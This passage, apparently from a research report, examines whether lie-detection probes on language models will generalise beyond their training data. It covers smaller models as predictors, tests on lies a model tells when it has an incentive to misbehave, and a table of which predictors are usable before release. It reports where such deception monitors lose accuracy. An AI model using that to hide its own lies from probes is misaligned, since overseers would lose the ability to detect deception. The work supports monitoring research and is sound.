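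This method uses no target data, so a developer could apply it before release. It improves a probe but doesn't predict how well the probe will work. The same 19 components gave an AUROC of 0.881 on one target and 0.662 on the other, and a developer could not have told from the ratings alone which target would score higher. All the results also come from one language model and one source dataset.

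### Smaller models as guides

Developers could test a method on a small language model to predict how it will do on a larger one. Clymer and colleagues compared reward models of several sizes with LLaMA-30B across their 69 shifts. For LoRA fine-tuning, the correlation between a smaller model's target accuracies and LLaMA-30B's was 0.74 at 3 billion parameters, 0.90 at 7 billion and 0.95 at 13 billion. The average correlation across all the fine-tuning and representation-reading methods they tested was 0.87 at 7 billion parameters and 0.92 at 13 billion.

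These correlations show that shifts that are hard for a small model tend to be hard for a larger one, but not that the same method will perform best in both. Clymer and colleagues warn that all their models are within about a factor of ten in size, so the pattern may not extend to much larger ones. Average accuracy improved with size on the extreme shifts but not on those designed to reveal a particular failure. In larger models, mistakes overlapped more with those of the untrained perplexity rule.

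ProbeDrift's scores suggest that the ranking of methods on one model is less likely to hold on another when the shift is large. Between Llama and Gemma, which are similar in size, the rank correlation of the same 11 methods is 0.81 in-distribution, 0.64 under leave-one-out and 0.22 in the furthest setting. These figures have the same weaknesses as the earlier ones, and matching rankings across two model families is harder than across two sizes of one family. Even so, a developer who chose a method on one model would have little reason to expect the same ranking on the other under a large shift.

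Testing a small model also requires labeled target data. The comparison can help predict how a new model will handle a known shift, but not an unknown one.

### Lies with a motive

Another proposal is to test probes on replies the model writes itself when it has an incentive to misbehave but no instruction to. These lies should be more like the ones that worry developers than instructed lies are, and they contain no instruction that a probe might detect instead of the lie.

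The audit study gives some support for including them. Its probes trained on instructed lies lost the least AUROC on a game whose prompts can also tell the model to lie. For Llama, AUROC was 0.18 lower on that game than on the training type, and 0.49 lower on multiple-choice answers under a hint of harm. A developer who tested only on further instructed lies would have greatly overestimated how well the probes generalise.

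This shows that such tests can expose a failure, but not that a probe that passes them will work on lies told for other motives. Results differed between kinds of unfamiliar lie within one study, as they did for Hopkins and colleagues. Testers also need separate evidence of what the model believed.

### What a developer can use before release

The usefulness of each predictor depends mainly on whether it requires labels from the target:

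| Predictor | What it requires | When it is usable |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution score | Labelled source data | Before release, mainly to compare similar methods |
| Leave-one-dataset-out score | Several labelled datasets | Before release, with mixed evidence that it predicts larger shifts |
| Components rated by a language model | Labelled source data and a language model | Before release, to improve a probe but not to forecast its score |
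| Tests on lies with a motive | Labelled replies and evidence of belief | Before release, to find failures |
| Results from a smaller model | A labelled version of the expected shift | Before release, for shifts already known |
| Divergence, or agreement between probes | Unlabelled target data | Once a sample of real traffic exists |
| λ in the limit on target error | Target labels | Only afterwards |
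| Weighted similarity to a target-trained probe | Target labels | Only afterwards |
| Components chosen by target AUROC | Target labels | Only afterwards |

With unlabelled traffic from a limited release, a developer could move from the tests in the upper rows to the checks on divergence and agreement. Those checks can show that the conversations are unfamiliar or that several probes no longer agree. The developer would still need to label some of the conversations to find out which probe, if any, was right.
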